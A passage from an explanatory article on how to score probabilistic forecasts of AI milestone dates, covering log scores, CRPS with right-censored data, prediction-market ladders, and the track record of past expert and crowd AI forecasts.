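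The third check is to change whatever the quotes don't determine, such as the prior, and see which results change. In the Dirichlet process example, changing the base distribution shifted the cumulative probability at year 7 by one percentage point and at year 20 by 13 points. An analyst could publish the year-7 probability as the forecaster's view, but should present the year-20 probability as partly an assumption.

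Angelini ran checks of this kind on the inflation distributions from Kalshi. He tried other rules for the tails, left out each inflation release in turn, and excluded prices older than a cut-off, which he varied from 24 hours down to one hour. The link between past surprises and the probability of high inflation held. Such checks can miss an error that all the versions share, for instance if traders' attitudes to risk distort every price in the same direction.

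### Scoring a forecast

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The *log score* is proper, and with logarithms to base 2 its unit is the bit:

log score = log₂(probability the forecast gave to what happened)

The best possible score is 0, which a forecast gets if it gave 100% to the outcome that occurs. If the milestone arrives between years 2 and 5, the invented forecaster, who gave that period 25%, scores log₂ 0.25 = −2 bits. Forecasters maximize their expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. For example, someone who believes there is a 45% chance of arrival by year 5 has an expected score of −0.99 bits if they state 45%, but −1.06 if they state 30% or 60%.

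Scoring a distribution by period uses only the quotes. An analyst can also score it by the logarithm of its density at the exact date the event occurred, but that score depends partly on how the analyst filled the gaps between quotes.

A milestone that hasn't arrived can still be scored, because its absence is an outcome too. The invented forecaster gave a 55% chance that the milestone would not arrive within five years. If it doesn't, the score is

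log₂ 0.55 = −0.86 bits

The final score is the sum of the scores for each period. A forecast scores log₂ 0.80 = −0.32 if the milestone does not arrive in the first two years, and another log₂ 0.69 = −0.54 if it does not arrive in the next three. If the milestone then arrives between years 5 and 10, the hazard for that period adds log₂ 0.36 = −1.46. The total is −2.32, the logarithm of the 20% that the forecaster originally gave to that period.

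A score of −0.86 means little without another forecast's score to compare it with. The fast colleague gave a 15% chance of no arrival by year 5, which scores −2.74, and the slow colleague gave 96%, which scores −0.06. The gap of 2.68 bits corresponds to a ratio of 0.96/0.15, or 6.4. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the slow colleague by 6.4 to 1.

Leaving out milestones that haven't arrived would favour forecasters who expect fast progress, since the sample would contain only early arrivals. Statisticians call observations that stop before the event *right-censored*. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* that the log score remains proper for such data, as long as the reason for stopping is unrelated to when the event would have happened. A forecasting site that withdrew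 a question because the milestone seemed close would break this condition.

### Credit for near misses

The log score ignores how near a miss was. A forecaster who put everything on 2031 and one who put everything on 2090 both score minus infinity if the milestone arrives in 2032. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) takes distance into account. It is the Brier score for "arrival by date s", added up over every date s. For arrival at year y,

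CRPS = ∫₀ʸ F(s)² ds + ∫ᵧ^∞ [1 − F(s)]² ds

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is measured in years, and lower is better. For someone who names one date with certainty, it is the time between that date and the actual arrival.

The formula fails for many AI forecasts because they give "never" some probability. 1 − F then never falls to zero, so the second integral is infinite if the milestone arrives. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by applying the cut-off to the forecast as well as the outcome. If scoring stops at year 5, the integrals stop there too, whether or not the milestone has arrived.

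The table scores the three invented forecasters at year 5. For the CRPS, it spreads their probabilities evenly within each period.

| Forecaster | No arrival: log score | No arrival: CRPS | Arrival at year 3: log score | Arrival at year 3: CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented forecaster | −0.86 | 0.36 | −2.00 | 0.89 |
| Fast colleague | −2.74 | 1.83 | −2.00 | 0.77 |
| Slow colleague | −0.06 | 0.00 | −5.06 | 1.88 |

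The two rules can rank forecasters differently. If the milestone arrives at year 3, the first two forecasters get the same log score because both put 25% on years 2 to 5, but the fast colleague gets a slightly better CRPS.

An earlier way of adapting the CRPS rewards dishonest forecasts. *Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a version that stops at the cut-off if the event hasn't happened but runs to infinity if it has. Rindt and colleagues showed that this version isn't proper, contrary to the paper's claim. Probability placed after year 5 can only hurt the forecaster, because it adds a penalty if the milestone arrives early and doesn't help if it doesn't. Someone who believes there is a 45% chance of arrival by year 5 would do better to claim that it is certain by then. In one of Rindt and colleagues' examples, a false distribution scored 1.6 and the true one 3.9 (lower is better), while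 the log score ranked the two correctly.

Jonkers and colleagues also warn against using the forecast under test to estimate what happened after observation stopped. In their simulations, scores that used the forecast this way sometimes ranked a wrong forecast above the true distribution. Their own scores, which avoid this, ranked the true distribution first.

### Scoring whether and when

The largest test of event-date distributions from prices is Fan and colleagues' study of Polymarket ladders on geopolitical conflicts. It scores 12,573 daily readings from 282 ladders, including ladders whose event never happened. The earlier split of each reading into π (whether the event happens) and G (when) also divides the log score exactly into two parts:

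log score = W + T

- W is log₂ π if the event happens by the last deadline, and log₂(1 − π) if it doesn't.
- T is the logarithm of the probability that G gave to the right interval, or zero if the event doesn't happen.

If the invented milestone arrives between years 2 and 5, W is log₂ 0.65 = −0.62 and T is log₂(0.25/0.65) = −1.38, for a total of −2. Uncertainty about timing accounts for more than two thirds of the loss.

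Fan, Sun and Zhao measure the information in prices by comparing each part with a simple reference forecast. The reference for "whether" is how often events happened in other ladders with a similar time left. The reference for "when" keeps the market's π but assumes the same chance of the event each day. Prices beat the first reference by 0.25 bits per reading and the second by 0.04, so about one eighth of the information in prices concerned timing.

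Part of this imbalance follows from the method, because T is zero whenever the event doesn't happen, and it didn't happen in two thirds of the readings. But even in the other third, prices gave only 0.11 bits of information about timing. It is also uncertain whether prices carry any timing information, because the 338 ladders concern only 45 separate conflicts and the 95% interval for the improvement in the timing score runs from −7% to 26%.

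Days when π was at least one half provided 96% of the timing information. When π was below 20%, prices predicted timing worse than a constant daily chance did. For 50 of the events, Fan, Sun and Zhao also read a date from the ladder one day before the event, taking the first deadline with a price of at least 0.5. Eight ladders had no such deadline. In the other 42, the implied date was typically 18 days too late.

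Short-term warnings from a ladder are still right more often than those from a single contract, but they miss more events. When Fan, Sun and Zhao treated a probability of at least 50% as a warning that the event would happen within a week, 44.5% of warnings from whole ladders were right, compared with 24.1% from the contract with the nearest suitable deadline. The ladders gave warnings for 19% of the events, compared with 44% for the single contracts.

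### Do these results apply to AI dates?

The figure of one eighth probably doesn't carry over, because the division between "whether" and "when" depends on the last deadline. Suppose a trader is sure that OpenAI will announce AGI eventually but expects it in 2035. If the ladder ends in 2030, that belief lowers π and counts as information about whether the announcement will happen, but if the ladder ran to 2100, the same belief would be almost entirely about timing.

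How well prices anticipate an event also depends on its type. One day before the first news report, prices were at or above 0.5 for all 51 central-bank decisions in the study but for only 56% of the unscheduled geopolitical events. The median price was 0.97 for talks, meetings and calls, and 0.32 for military strikes. An AI milestone could resemble either, because traders can watch benchmark results improve and companies prepare a launch, but a research breakthrough may come with as little warning as a strike.

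The geopolitical ladders also cover weeks or months, so they provide little evidence of how traders price events years away, where the cost of waiting is much larger. The first reference forecast has no good equivalent for AI, since nobody has a record of how often milestones like AGI arrive within five years. The finding most likely to carry over is that a ladder gives useful information about an event's date only once the event looks likely. An AI ladder with a π of 15% may give a reasonable idea of the chance that the event happens by the last deadline, but very little information about the year.

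### How have earlier AI forecasts done?

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Forecasts of narrower milestones provide some evidence. The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked researchers when 32 tasks, such as writing simple Python code or folding laundry, would become feasible. Levermore (2023) scored the median answers six and a half years later. Because the survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year of trying, he compared the outcomes with the forecasts for five and a half years. He judged that the researchers had expected about nine tasks to be feasible by then and that ten were, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15 because many cases were debatable.

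The Brier score was 0.21. It would have been about 0.27 if every forecast had been one and a half times later, and 0.29 if every forecast had been sooner by the same factor. The researchers were therefore about right on the overall pace, but progress was faster than they expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

Levermore scored the researchers' median answers without recovering a distribution for each task. If the answers were 10% at three years and 50% at ten, he counted the forecast for 5.5 years as 10%, which he worried was unfair to the researchers. Joining each task's answers in his published table with straight lines gives 9.2 expected tasks and a Brier score of 0.22, so the shortcut made little difference.

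The score is less impressive because, for the tasks in the same table, a forecast of 29% for every task, the average of the interpolated probabilities, would also have scored 0.22. The researchers had some idea of which tasks would happen sooner, since half of the eight tasks they gave at least 50% had happened, compared with a quarter of the rest. But their probabilities for the tasks they considered less likely were too low, which cancelled out the benefit.

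Later forecasts of benchmark results have mostly been too cautious:

| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament: gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% chance (experts), 2.3% (superforecasters) | Reached in July 2025 |
| Late 2025 panel: best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro programming problems in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% |
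| April–May 2026 panel: longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers 169 experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts gave an average probability of 25% to the results that occurred, and the superforecasters gave 10%. On climate technology, both groups instead expected too much progress.

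The second row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026). The median expert didn't expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% about two. Other models had already solved three of the problems between them. The forecast error is still large, but it is based on very few problems. The last row, from the Forecasting Research Institute's update on timelines, uses METR's measure, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

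Not every forecast was too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on forecasts from 421 people, mostly early in their careers, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), too low for a cybersecurity benchmark (62% forecast, 82% actual), and too high for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 81% actual). They expected the combined annualized revenue of three AI companies to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30 billion. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the scenario *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 85% by mid-2025 when the best actual score was 74.5%.

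Metaculus has a longer record. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* covers 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 whose answers are numbers or dates, and finds that the community's forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. This is a weak test, but the individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend.

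### Why a good short-range record says little about the tail

A score can't distinguish two forecasts that agree up to the day of scoring. Jonkers and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited data identify a distribution only up to the latest date at which somebody could still observe the event. Five years without arrival tests the invented forecaster's 55%, but not how that 55% should be divided between the 2040s and "never".

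Forecasts that differ slightly in the short run are nearly as hard to tell apart. The Weibull and the lognormal fitted to years 2 and 10 differ by only about two percentage points at year 5, yet their 90th percentiles are almost ten years apart. If the lognormal were correct, scoring at year 5 would favour it by an average of 0.002 bits per milestone, so it would take about 1,400 independent milestones of this kind to reach odds of 8 to 1 in its favour.

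The records of real forecasters support this. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. One reason is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what high scores mean. Someone may expect a model to solve nearly every coding problem in a test and still think decades of work remain before it can run a software company. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions had no clear relationship with their views on the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100.

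The underestimates in the table are a good reason to raise the same experts' forecasts for next year's benchmarks. They are a weaker reason to change the panel's 2050 median for AGI, because that date also depends on obstacles that current benchmarks don't measure. They are an even weaker reason to change the panel's 20% chance of no AGI before 2100.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would put the experts ahead by about three bits in log score, while a no would put the superforecasters ahead by only 0.12 bits.
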